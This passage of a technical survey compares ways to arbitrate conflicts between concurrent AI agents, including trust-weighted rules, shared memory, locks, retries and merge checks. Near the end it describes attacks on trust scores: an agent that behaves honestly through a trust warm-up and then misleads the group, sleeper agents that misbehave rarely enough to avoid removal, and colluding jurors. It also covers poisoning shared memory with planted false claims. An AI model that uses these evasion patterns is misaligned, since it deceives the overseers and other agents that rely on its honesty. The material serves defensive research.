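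The QACC result is also weaker than it looks. Jlassi and colleagues ran versions of the rule that used only trust or only recency. Because both were fixed at 0.5, these versions could not separate rival claims, yet they decided 85 cases, presumably ones without a real disagreement. If so, CRT decided only about 17 disputed questions and incorrectly overwrote the right answer in four of them, or 24%. Last-writer-wins did so in 54 of about 358, or 15%. Seventeen cases are too few to conclude that CRT is worse at settling disputes, but its low overwrite rate on QACC seems to come from rarely deciding disputed questions. The gain on MSM is more reliable. At most 192 cases in MSM can have been undisputed, and leaving them out would only change the rates to about 14% and 25%.

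Even a perfect arbiter would have made many errors on QACC, because none of the claims was right in 55 of the 59 cases that CRT decided wrongly.

### When leaving a conflict open pays

Letting a system decline to choose between conflicting claims helps only if a simpler rule would often choose wrongly. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) tested a shared memory that keeps conflicting claims and can decline to choose between them. On 282 questions from a public benchmark, keeping only the latest claim was right 97.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Declining to decide close conflicts reduced accuracy to 64.9%, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. The system lost about 92 right answers to avoid one wrong one.

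The same caution was much more useful when agents could check the facts. Volkov and colleagues also built 50 synthetic tasks in which an agent could verify facts before acting, with the same limit on checks for every kind of memory. Agents with a cautious memory completed all 50. Agents whose memory had overwritten the losing claims completed 30 and acted confidently on a wrong belief in the other 20. Agents whose memory kept every claim but always selected one completed 40. Leaving a conflict undecided therefore does much less harm when a person or program can check the facts.

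The agents can also settle the conflict themselves. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, had three agents debate questions using a shared memory. For 122 questions they planted a false claim and dated it 30 days later than the true one, so that recency favoured it. The memory gave the agents either only its top-ranked claim or all the conflicting claims, ranked and with their origins. When the agents saw all the claims, their answers' average score for overlap with the correct wording rose from 0.116 to 0.456, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of questions on which the false claim succeeded fell from 22 to 7.

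Khan and colleagues first measured a gain of only 0.084 on poisoned questions, because their search stopped after 40 connections between facts and missed about three quarters of the planted contradictions. Raising the limit to 200 produced the larger effect. Their approach suits a memory that agents read and reason about, but is less suitable for the shop's status, which must be either open or closed.

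Keeping every contribution can also make a result worse if nobody reconciles them. *S-Bus* tested several agents writing to one shared item. When version checks prevented agents from silently overwriting each other, a language model judged 100% of the finished items to be contradictory, compared with 85.6% under last-writer-wins. Last-writer-wins had removed some contradictions by discarding some of the agents' work. When each agent wrote to its own item, the checks made no difference to coherence.

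### What trust adds to a decision

Jlassi and colleagues report that dropping trust hurt CRT the most on MSM, raising incorrect overwrites from 12.7% to 24.2%. But the version with the 24.2% rate uses only evidence, so it drops recency as well. Another version isolates trust better because it keeps all three components and gives every source a trust score of 0.5.

| Version of CRT on MSM | Selective accuracy | Coverage | Incorrect overwrites |
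|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 69.2% | 57.7% | 12.7% |
| Trust fixed at 0.5 | 63.2% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| Trust only | 64.0% | 54.0% | 13.3% |
| Evidence only | 57.7% | 83.7% | 24.2% |

Using trust alone worked almost as well as using the full rule. With trust fixed, overwrites rose only to 15.5%, but coverage fell by almost half, so trust seems to have helped mainly by separating claims that would otherwise have been too close to decide between.

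The conditions were favourable, though, because Jlassi and colleagues estimated each source's reliability from cases with known answers, and the benchmark's sources had lasting differences in reliability. On PHEME, which uses real data, removing trust changed about 10% of decisions, while removing evidence changed about 30%.

Khan and colleagues found no benefit from trust scores in their debate system. Using the scores to rank what the agents retrieved had no measurable effect, and using them to decide which claims to store lowered the average score by 0.075. The trust score rated each claim partly by whether the memory already contained the things it mentioned. The planted lies always met that test, while only 53% of correct answers did. This doesn't contradict the MSM result, because CRT bases trust on checked outcomes, but it shows that a number called a "trust score" doesn't necessarily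 predict the truth.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for admitting claims to a shared memory, using teams of agents built on four families of language models. One rule accepted only fresh claims with a source labelled authoritative and no contradicting evidence. Under that rule, a separate model that answered questions from the memory repeated a false claim in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer.

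The rule's success depended mostly on the labels. It failed completely in scenarios that supplied no authoritative source, and it could admit a false claim that was labeled authoritative. It also admitted only 13% to 48% of the true claims, so fewer errors again came with lower coverage.

Li and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge, a comparison missing from the tests of OpenKedge and CRT. The judge admitted at least 98% of false claims with two model families, and 33% and 47% with the other two. The rule based on source labels admitted 12% to 16%. These errors matter because the answering model repeated a false claim at least 97% of the time when memory held no competing claim.

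### Trust that goes out of date

The closest test of outdated trust comes from mobile networks, where the arbiter relies on a prediction instead of an actor's record. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) simulates two programs that request different transmission powers for the same station, one to save energy and the other to improve coverage. The arbiter uses a model of the network, called a digital twin, to predict which compromise will work best.

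Almohammedi and colleagues then made the twin increasingly inaccurate about interference from neighbouring stations. An arbiter that always relied on the twin made perfect choices at first. When the twin's figure for the neighbours' power was off by 10 dB, a factor of ten, the arbiter's average loss compared with the best choice reached 11.19 on a scale that combines data speed and power use. An arbiter that monitored the twin's accuracy lost only 0.55.

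The monitoring is simple. After each decision, the arbiter compares the predicted result with the real one and updates a running average:

new average error = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops following the twin and uses the best setting so far. If the error jumps from 0 to a steady 2, the average passes 1 after two decisions, while a lifetime success rate reacts far more slowly.

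An arbiter for AI agents could monitor trust scores in the same way, provided it learned soon after each decision whether it was right. A radio network measures the result immediately, but a wrong entry in a customer record may go unnoticed for months. The test also favours the method, because Almohammedi and colleagues chose the threshold of 1 for doing best on the runs they report, and because the fallback works only while the best setting changes slowly.

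### Repeatable decisions and useful progress

Jlassi and colleagues tested whether CRT reaches the same state when it processes the same operations again. When they submitted the operations one at a time, it always did. When they submitted them concurrently, CRT reached the same state in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on the other two. The runs differed only in which claims ended up active.

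One of the workloads with no matching runs contained only compatible writes. Jlassi and colleagues attribute false conflicts of this kind to a timing fault in the software and say the fault needs fixing before several writers use the system. The formula is repeatable, but the software around it can still give it different comparisons from run to run. OpenKedge's single ordered log avoids this, but He and Yu don't say whether the proposals arrived in a different order in each run, which would have been a harder test.

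An arbiter can also be perfectly repeatable but almost useless. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five rules for handling conflicts when scripted agents on a grid want the same square. In one task, six agents had to pass through a doorway within 24 steps. The table shows how many reached their goal and how many were blocked at least eight times in a row.

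| Rule when agents want the same square | Reached their goal | Blocked eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Apply moves in order of arrival | 89.6% | 4.2% |
| Fixed ranking | 91.7% | 7.6% |
| Random ranking | 90.3% | 6.9% |
| Rotating ranking | 88.9% | 8.3% |

Rejecting every contender gives the same result whatever order the requests arrive in, but most agents never got through the doorway. In another task, where four agents had to visit a shared centre, none finished under this rule and all finished under the other four. Applying moves in order of arrival was the only rule whose result depended on that order, yet it did about as well at the doorway as the rankings. The random ranking is also repeatable, because the system saves the ranks, which it draws before looking at the order of arrival.

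Chen and colleagues also examined 30 archived runs with real language models. In the part of the record they could reconstruct, the models made 5,379 proposals, of which only 150 led to moves. No two agents ever competed for the same free square, so all five rules would have produced identical results. Differences between arbiters may therefore be hard to detect in ordinary use, even if they are large in a test built around a doorway.

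### Deadlines and competing goals

Some arbiters are slow, but the delay probably doesn't matter for most AI agents. CRT took an average of 0.50 seconds to save a write when claims were compatible and 0.84 seconds when they conflicted. OpenKedge took 11 ms, but that covers only evaluating policies. Even 0.84 seconds is under 2% of a 45-second agent run.

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arbiter with a tighter deadline, 100 ms. The arbiter sets the controls of a mobile network several times a second, using requests from programs designed to speed up connections, lower energy use, reduce interference or balance loads. It never breaks physical limits or the operator's fixed rules, and it meets the remaining targets as far as possible in the operator's order of priority. On a real radio testbed, the median decision took 13.3 ms, but 10.7% of decisions missed the deadline.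 In those cases, the arbiter used an action it had already verified as safe.

In simulation, the arbiter broke no limits or fixed rules, even when the requests were badly wrong. Carrying out the programs' requests directly broke a physical limit in at least 85% of rounds. Trimming the requests to fit the physical limits still left at least one protected user below the guaranteed speed in 65% to 92% of rounds.

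Xia and colleagues also varied the priorities, which He and Yu did not. When every target had equal priority, protected users fell short of their target by up to 0.1 megabits per second, while strict ranking kept their shortfall near zero. At the highest load, other users were 21.7 megabits per second short under strict ranking, and equal priority reduced their shortfall by at most 0.7. Strict ranking barely hurt other users in this case, mainly because the protected users needed so little.

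Their arbiter also reports to each program which targets it relaxed and which limits prevented those targets from being met. With this information, a program run by a language model missed its own target in 24% of rounds. It missed in at least 79% of rounds when it received only a yes or no, or no feedback. An agent with these details can request something achievable.

Xia and colleagues could measure whether the network followed the operator's priorities because the operator had stated them. Success is harder to measure when the parties have different goals and no agreed ranking of them. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) studies such a conflict on a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to cut costs by running diesel generators and discharging batteries during an expensive hour. The other agent's goal was to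 save the diesel and charge the batteries in case of an outage.

The agents either negotiated directly, used a language model as mediator, or submitted proposals to a fixed formula that gave more weight to whichever agent had moved further towards a compromise. Over 20 trials, all three methods produced similar results on average, using very little diesel and discharging the batteries modestly. Taking the midpoint of the two agents' positions would have run the generators at half power and left the batteries idle. Ranking one agent above the other would have given the higher-ranked agent everything it requested.

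In the trials that Poudel and colleagues describe in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The formula had produced no agreement after ten rounds because the second agent refused to let the batteries discharge. The system then settled the outcome by imposing the last weighted average, although an agent had still not accepted it. There is no correct battery setting to compare the outcome with, so an error rate like the one for MSM would be meaningless.

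## Experiments with concurrent AI agents under locks, retries and notifications

An arbiter can rank proposals only if something has identified them as conflicting. In the case that Lyu and colleagues traced on a live cluster, an ordinary check would have found no conflict. One agent was repairing faulty services while another made a trial copy of one of them. The cluster ran Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. A bad update had left three services, called geo, profile and reservation, on the wrong image (the packaged version of a program). The agents then did the following:

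- The repairing agent lists the services and notes the three with the wrong image.
- At 4.5 seconds, the copying agent reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
- At 6.1 seconds, it creates the trial copy from that image.
- At 8.2 seconds, the repairing agent corrects the three services on its list.

The repairing agent's final check listed the new copy, but the agent judged that it wasn't part of the incident. Both agents reported success. The copy had no running instances yet, so nothing would have gone wrong until the next release sent customers to it.

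If the agents had run one after the other, the copy would have ended up on the correct image in either order. The copying agent would have copied the repaired image if the repair had come first, and the repairing agent would have found four faulty services instead of three if the copy had come first.

The agents wrote to different objects, so a check for clashing writes would not detect a conflict. OpenKedge's test of whether two facts can both be true would not detect one either, unless somebody had written a rule that the copy must match the original. The conflict is in what the agents read. In any serial order, the copying agent would have to come first because it read geo before the repair, but the repairing agent would also have to come first because it made its list before the copy existed.

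### An order fixed at launch

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, lets both agents keep working and tells one of them when something it has read changes. Its rules are:

- Every agent gets a place in a serial order when it starts.
- A read includes changes by agents earlier in the order and hides changes by later ones.
- If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
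- If a write arrives after a later agent has already changed the same object, the system undoes the later change, using what the tool saved beforehand, and puts the two in the right order. It skips this step if the later change would have replaced the earlier one anyway.
- An action that nobody can undo waits until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two-way notifications could continue forever. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each is then notified of the other's write, both halve again and write 2, then 1, and never finish. With a fixed order, the first agent leaves x at 4. Only the second receives a notification, and it corrects y to 2 and stops. Running the agents one after the other would give the same result.

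Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final state is always one that the agents could have produced by running in the chosen order. They imagine a run in which every read and write happens at its agent's place in that order. Every dependency then points from an earlier agent to a later one, so no agent can have to come both before and after another. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent succeeds when it runs alone from a suitable starting state, and every possible order of the tasks gives each agent such a state.
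- Agents act on the shared state only through registered tools that declare what they read and write, and they deal with each notification before acting again.
- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and corrects exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

The third assumption is unusual because it makes the guarantee depend on a language model's judgment, whereas a database can abort a transaction without relying on the program that issued it to interpret the reason.

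### The cost of locks and retries

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair for each method. The tasks in their two benchmarks never conflict with each other, so the researchers took five office tasks and five cluster-maintenance tasks and wrote a conflicting task for each. A trial passed if its final state matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

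The table shows average speed and token use relative to running the agents in turn, and how long each method took in one run of the Kubernetes case. (Tokens are the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.)

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Kubernetes case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 1.00× | 1.00× | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Locks | 1.04× | higher | 53.1 s |
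| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s |

Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Because the pairs were built to conflict, this figure doesn't indicate how often agents fail in ordinary work.

Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, mostly because agents read widely when they start. In the Kubernetes case, the repairing agent had read the whole list of services, so its lock blocked the creation of the copy. The copying agent had read geo, so its lock blocked the repair. After about 16 seconds the system aborted the copying agent, which had to start again.

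Abort-and-retry let the copying agent finish its first run and then discarded that run, wasting about 32 seconds of work. Under CoAgent, the same agent was notified that geo's image had changed, read it again and replaced the copy's image with a single command. It finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the repair, compared with about 29 seconds under abort-and-retry.

CoAgent's pass rate was about 5% lower than when the agents ran in turn. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. With so few trials, the true rate of these errors could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Errors could also accumulate in larger teams. If agents had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each of 20 important notifications in a run, about 64% of runs would contain at least one mistake. Lyu and colleagues used a budget model, though, and a stronger one would probably make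 fewer mistakes.

Retries are much more attractive when agents reason only briefly. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had several agents try to cancel the same retail order or change its address, with one short model call between reading and writing. Locks that covered only individual tool calls allowed as many violations as no control at all, three per run with four agents and seven with eight, because another agent could still write between an agent's read and its write.

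Abort-and-retry prevented all these violations by rejecting three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight, apparently because one agent succeeded each time and the others had to retry. In a harder test that added random faults to 10% of calls, abort-and-retry finished 82% of runs cleanly and Atomix finished 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version of that test, the model call took about 0.7 seconds, so a retry wasted little time. The results are therefore compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, whose agents lost half a minute of work.

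### Reads and effects that the system misses

A system can notify an agent of a change, or reject its outdated write, only if it has a record of what the agent has read. *S-Bus* describes a server that logs every item an agent fetches and rejects a write if any of those items has since changed. In a test where agents planned data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated view of the shared data with the check off, compared with none of 638 with it on.

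However, the log missed much of what agents relied on. On the main workload, only 26.1% of the items agents used in a step appeared in that step's traffic, apparently because agents often worked from what they had read earlier. Keeping the log for a whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the items agents reported using. But agents hadn't used all the items they reported. An automated judge put the share of false reports at 32%, and a human checker put it at 49%. Correcting for false reports lowered coverage to below 70%. A check based on such a log can therefore miss many conflicts, even if it prevents every conflict it detects.

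Atomix and CoAgent instead require each tool to declare what it reads and changes, which takes about 17 lines of code per tool in Atomix. Atomix keeps a list of an agent's reads and changes, closes it when the agent finishes a unit of work, and makes the changes final only when no earlier work on the same resources is still pending.

The declaration also states whether an action is reversible. Atomix holds back an email until the rest of the work is final. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed. Atomix sent none of these emails, while a system that relied on undoing completed steps sent 400. Atomix delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. But it can't guarantee that either both of two emails go out or neither does, because the second may fail after the first has been sent.

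These protections depend on correct declarations. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. In another test, declarations that listed too few resources led to 66 violations in 200 trials. Listing too many resources is safer, because it only makes agents wait unnecessarily.

Many agents that maintain servers work through a command line, which can change almost anything without declaring it. Lyu and colleagues added a second agent that can inspect the system but not change it, and that builds tools on request, each declaring what it changes. Over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools. The working agent passed 63 tasks with these tools, while an agent with a free command line passed 45. The tools seem to have helped partly by suggesting what to check. The test shows that an agent can still get its work done through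 declared tools. It had no competing agents, so it doesn't show that the declarations would catch every conflict.

People are harder to include. The shop's owner would probably edit the page through an ordinary web form, which bypasses the registered tools. CoAgent could then miss the change and never notify the scheduling agent. These experiments tested only agents, so they don't show how well notifications work when people change the same resource.

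### Separate workspaces and shared files

Coding agents can avoid interfering with each other by working on separate copies of the code and merging them at the end. Yang and colleagues cite a system called CAID, which scored 63.3% on a benchmark when its agents had separate workspaces and 55.5% when they didn't. A single agent scored 57.2%, so Yang and colleagues argue that uncontrolled sharing can make several agents perform worse than one.

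Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, tested a third arrangement, in which agents share one workspace but the system checks every write. Their system, STORM, rejects a write if any file the agent has read, including the target file, has changed since the agent read it. The agent then receives the current version, a summary of the changes and a short reservation on the file, which stops two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work. This is optimistic validation applied to single edits, so an agent whose write is rejected usually loses one edit rather than its whole run.

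The experiment used 16 code repositories. Up to four agents wrote missing code, and automated tests checked it. Each table cell gives the average pass rate across repositories, followed by the share of all tests passed.

| Model | Single agent | Separate workspaces | Shared with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
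| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

STORM's checked sharing beat separate workspaces with every model, both in total tests passed and in the average across repositories. Compared with a single agent, STORM passed more tests in total with all three models, but its average across repositories was higher with only one. The two measures differ because a few large repositories contain most of the tests, and these benefit most from several agents working at once. STORM also cost about twice as much per point as a single agent when both used Claude.

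The method of merging agents' work matters too. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) had two agents build a financial ledger in separate workspaces, then combined their files by last-writer-wins, keeping the later version of each file. A language model gave the results an average quality score of 0.456 out of 1, compared with 0.544 for a single agent. One agent's main server file had silently replaced the other's.

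Two agents in a shared workspace scored 0.575, and 0.669 when they could also message each other and claim files before editing them. The advantage over separate workspaces is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to determine how much of it comes from the claims. Two agents that each pick one of five files at random will pick the same one 20% of the time. A claim gives the file to whichever agent asks first, which is reasonable when the agents share a goal and either could do the work.

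AgentRoom's shared workspace uses a CRDT to merge edits character by character. Cho and Lee point out that if two agents insert incompatible definitions of the same function, the merge will keep both and the program will break. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) ran 600 trials of a similar system, half with agents working in parallel and half in sequence. Every trial finished with identical copies and no failed merges. However, Pugachev inspected 60 of the results by hand and found duplicate declarations, mismatched types and similar faults at a rate of about 5–10%. That estimate is preliminary and hard to reconcile with the rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones that Pugachev also gives.

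Parallel work wasn't reliably faster than sequential work. It ranged from 21.1% faster on one task to 39.4% slower on another. The slowdown came partly from the agents writing more code, up to 189% more on the slowest task.

### Merge conflicts in public repositories

Outside the laboratory, agents submit pull requests to public code repositories, proposing changes that a project can accept or reject. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the projects' existing code and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. The sample excludes merged requests, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower.

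Larger changes conflicted more often, from about 10% of requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% of those that changed around 25. The conflict rate also ranged from 15.4% for GitHub Copilot to 32.3% for OpenAI Codex, but the products may work on different kinds of projects and tasks.

These figures cover conflicts between a pull request and the main version of the code, which people and agents may both have changed. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, instead merged pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. The requests conflicted in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same product and 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products.

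Xu and colleagues' results don't establish that agents from different products coordinate worse than agents from the same product. The study took one pair from each repository, and only 122 of its 2,807 repositories had overlapping requests from different products. Those 122 repositories may be busier or more tightly connected than the rest. Agents from the same product can also have different principals, as when two developers each send a Codex agent.

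About 58% of the conflicts involved different edits to the same part of a file. In another 27%, one request changed a file that the other deleted, and in 15% both created a file with the same name but different contents. A merge without textual conflicts can still produce a program that doesn't work.

### Checking the reasons for a change

Version checks mostly cover files and records inside one system, but an agent may also rely on a certificate, a rule or a permission held elsewhere. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends the work on OpenKedge to such cases. In its example, a purchasing agent reads the stock level, looks up a supplier's certificate, applies a spending policy and confirms that a manager has approved the order. These are the agent's data, evidence, policy and authority, and any of them can change while it reasons.

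He and Yu call their guarantee "cognitive serializability". It requires a moment at which everything the agent relied on is still valid and the change can take its place in a serial order. The system works in three steps:

1. A trusted component records everything the agent sees and seals the record together with the proposal. The agent can't leave out an inconvenient input.
2. Before the write, the system locks the relevant local data. It also asks outside parties, such as the issuer of the certificate, to keep their answers unchanged until the write is safely stored.
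3. It compares the current values with the record. In the strict version, any change leads to rejection. A more lenient version checks whether the proposal is still acceptable under the current values.

The record separates a document's contents from its status. A supplier's certificate can be byte-for-byte identical to the file the agent read even though the issuer has since replaced it, so a check of the contents alone would pass.

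The lenient version has to check all the current values together. Suppose an agent proposes ordering 50 units when 20 are already on order and the limit is 100. If the number already on order rises to 45, the total is 95, which is still acceptable. If instead the limit falls to 80, the total is 70, which is also acceptable. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80.

He and Yu's own version of this example contains an error. Their order is for 60 units, so the total after both changes is 105, above the limit of 80. They correctly call this combination invalid in one passage, but list it as valid in the test results and report that the lenient version accepted it in every run. Either the write-up is wrong or the prototype accepted an order it should have rejected.

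That case was one of 28 scripted situations that He and Yu ran 100 times each. When an approval was revoked before the write, an ordinary database accepted the change every time and the strict version rejected it every time. The checks added an average of 3.22 ms, which is negligible next to the simulated agents' average reasoning time of 1.4 seconds. The tests show that the prototype mostly follows its own rules, but they don't measure how often real agents act on an expired premise.

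### Why an age limit is weaker

A recency bound is a much cruder check because it measures only the age of a reading. Suppose the bound is ten minutes and the fact being read changes at random, once an hour on average. The check accepts a ten-minute-old reading despite a 15% chance that it is wrong. If a decision depends on four such readings of separate facts that change independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 49%. The check also rejects an 11-minute-old reading, which would still be correct 83% of the time.

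An expiry date has the same weakness unless the issuer guarantees that nothing will change before then. A manager's approval might be marked as valid until 10:00 but withdrawn at 9:30. In He and Yu's tests, an ordinary database accepted information that was no longer valid in 72.1% of runs when the only protection was a future expiry date. An expiry date is sufficient if the issuer can't withdraw its answer early, the clocks agree closely enough, and the write is certain to finish in time.

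An age limit has the advantage of needing no cooperation from anyone else. In the shop, the scheduling agent might rely on a notice about a burst water pipe that the water company has since withdrawn. Commit-time checking would need the water company to confirm the notice and promise not to change it for a moment, which few websites offer. The strict method would have to reject the proposal. He and Yu prove that this can't be avoided, because a system that can't tell a valid situation from an invalid one can't accept the valid one without sometimes accepting the invalid one.

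If the connection fails during a write, an outside party that issued a promise may not learn whether the write succeeded. He and Yu's method keeps the promise in force until there is proof either way, which is safe but could block other changes indefinitely. For opening hours, setting an age limit and then rechecking the source is probably good enough. The full method makes more sense for large payments or changes to medical records.

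### When the order determines the outcome

In the Kubernetes case, running the agents one after the other, in either order, leaves the copy on the correct image, so nobody has to choose between them. Ordering and repair can fully resolve such a conflict. They also work for the scheduling agent's outdated table and for lost updates, where both actors' changes can be kept.

The order matters more for the two agents that each try to make one part of the shop's page match the other. As with locks, both parts could end up showing the shop as open or both as closed, and only one is correct. Someone needs to check whether the shop is open, because otherwise the result will depend arbitrarily on CoAgent's launch order.

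Checking the door doesn't help the two owners who want different things on Monday. If each sends an agent to set the status, neither agent has anything to repair, and under CoAgent's rules the change made by the agent later in the order stands. The result is serializable, but one owner has been overruled because of an order that neither owner may have known about.

A designer could use the order to express authority, but would have to put the highest-ranked actor last to give it the final word. That actor would also have to deal with notifications about everyone else's changes and wait for all the other actors before doing anything irreversible, which seems a poor arrangement for a busy owner. A simpler design would have a separate rule for who decides and use the order only for timing.

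It is often unclear which kind of conflict a system faces. When one pull request edits a file that another deletes, the deleting agent may only have moved the code. A notification would then let the editing agent apply its change in the new place. But it may also be that one developer wants to remove a feature that another is paying to improve. Xu and colleagues' data can't distinguish these cases because a merge tool records only which files clash, not what the principals wanted.

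## Attacks on trust scores in simulations and in a live registry

An arbiter that favours trusted actors gives every actor a reason to raise its trust score. Researchers have studied the consequences in simulations, where they choose which agents misbehave, and in a public registry of AI agents, where they have to infer which agents misbehave from the records.

### Trust earned on test questions

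In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) placed one attacker in groups of four to eight language-model agents that answered multiple-choice questions together. Half of the 200 questions tested common sense, and half asked which software tool suited a request. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then exchanged messages and could revise their answers over ten rounds, while the attacker kept defending a randomly chosen wrong answer.

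Abedini and colleagues counted the attack as successful against an honest agent if that agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they counted only questions that every honest agent got right when no attacker was present.

In the trust experiments, the system's owner tested the agents on questions with known answers and gave each agent a trust weight. Every message then carried its sender's weight, and the agents had instructions to follow the most trusted senders rather than the majority. No agent could see or change its own weight. The owner set the weights in one of these ways:

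- In a warm-up, each agent answered ten test questions. Its weight was the square of the share it got right, so eight right answers gave 0.8², or 0.64. The weights then stayed fixed.
- With random checks, every agent started at 0.5, and the owner updated the weights after a random 20% of the real questions.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded with each language model.

| Trust weights and attacker | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
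|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Warm-up, attacker honest until it ends | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Warm-up and random checks, same attacker | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Trust weights worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start. The warm-up cut the attacker's success rate by at least half with every model. Random checks helped with four models but made MiniMax M2.5 more vulnerable, although Abedini and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

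The warm-up made the attack much more successful when the attacker answered the test questions correctly and only then began to mislead the others. With GPT-OSS 120B, the attack succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 9% without any trust weights. An attacker with ten right answers has a weight of 1, while an honest agent with eight has 0.64. The weights are fixed, so the attacker's later behaviour can't lower its weight, and the other agents follow the attacker because they are instructed to.

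Continuing random checks after the warm-up undid most of the damage, but with three of the five models, the group still did worse than with no trust weights. This attacker knew exactly when the warm-up ended, which Abedini and colleagues call the worst case. But an agent inside a company might know this nearly as well if its test tasks look different from its normal work.

Abedini and colleagues also fitted the discussions to the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, in which each person's opinion combines their first view with a weighted average of everyone's current views. The model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. It also gives a sense of how much a trust weight matters. Suppose a group has five honest agents, each giving 20% weight to its own first answer and 80% to the group, and one attacker that never changes its mind.

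- If the attacker has a fifth of the weight in the group average, its view makes up 54% of the group's final opinion.
- If its weight falls to a tenth, its share falls to 40%.
- If its weight rises to a half, its share rises to 72%.

Even without extra trust, a stubborn agent has far more influence than its weight suggests, because it sways the other agents without ever changing its own position. A trust score that rewards early good behaviour gives such an attacker even more influence.

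The attack's success also depended on the attacker's position. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded 33% of the time when all agents talked to each other. When all messages passed through one central agent, it succeeded 65% of the time if the attacker was that agent and 24% if it was not. A language model that arbitrates between agents is in that central position. Central arbitration therefore seems to limit the damage one bad agent can do, but a compromised arbiter would do more damage than any other compromised agent.

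### Slow to gain, fast to lose

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against "sleeper agents", which behave well until something triggers them. It screens the instructions that agents send each other. A small language model passes the clearly harmless ones, and a jury of other agents votes on the rest, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

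The verdict updates the sender's trust score, a Beta score in which an unsafe action counts many times as much as a safe one. If the score falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a new one that has the same role but none of the old agent's memory.

Li and colleagues tested this on teams of coding agents, using four agent frameworks and five language models. The tests included five ordinary tasks for every malicious one. The table gives averages.

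| Defence | Malicious actions blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Remove an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each message separately, blocked 48.7% of malicious actions. DynaTrust still blocked about 80% without its trust history, so most of its advantage comes from the rest of the system. However, without the history it also wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary tasks. The history seems most useful for telling an agent that makes an occasional mistake from one that keeps misbehaving.

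Making that distinction takes time. In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the agent's score dropped at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. The system removed the agent only at turn 69. It might never remove an agent that misbehaves less often. If an unsafe action counts ten times as much as a safe one, an agent that misbehaves in 10% of its actions settles at a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 10 × 0.1), or about 0.47. Its long-run score would fall below 0.3 only if it misbehaved in more than about 19% of its actions.

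The replacement also starts with a clean record. That makes sense if the old agent's memory was the problem, for example because it had read malicious text. If the fault is in the model or its standing instructions, the replacement has the same fault and a better score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious agents could also dominate a jury and clear its own members.

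### Reputation in a simulated crowd

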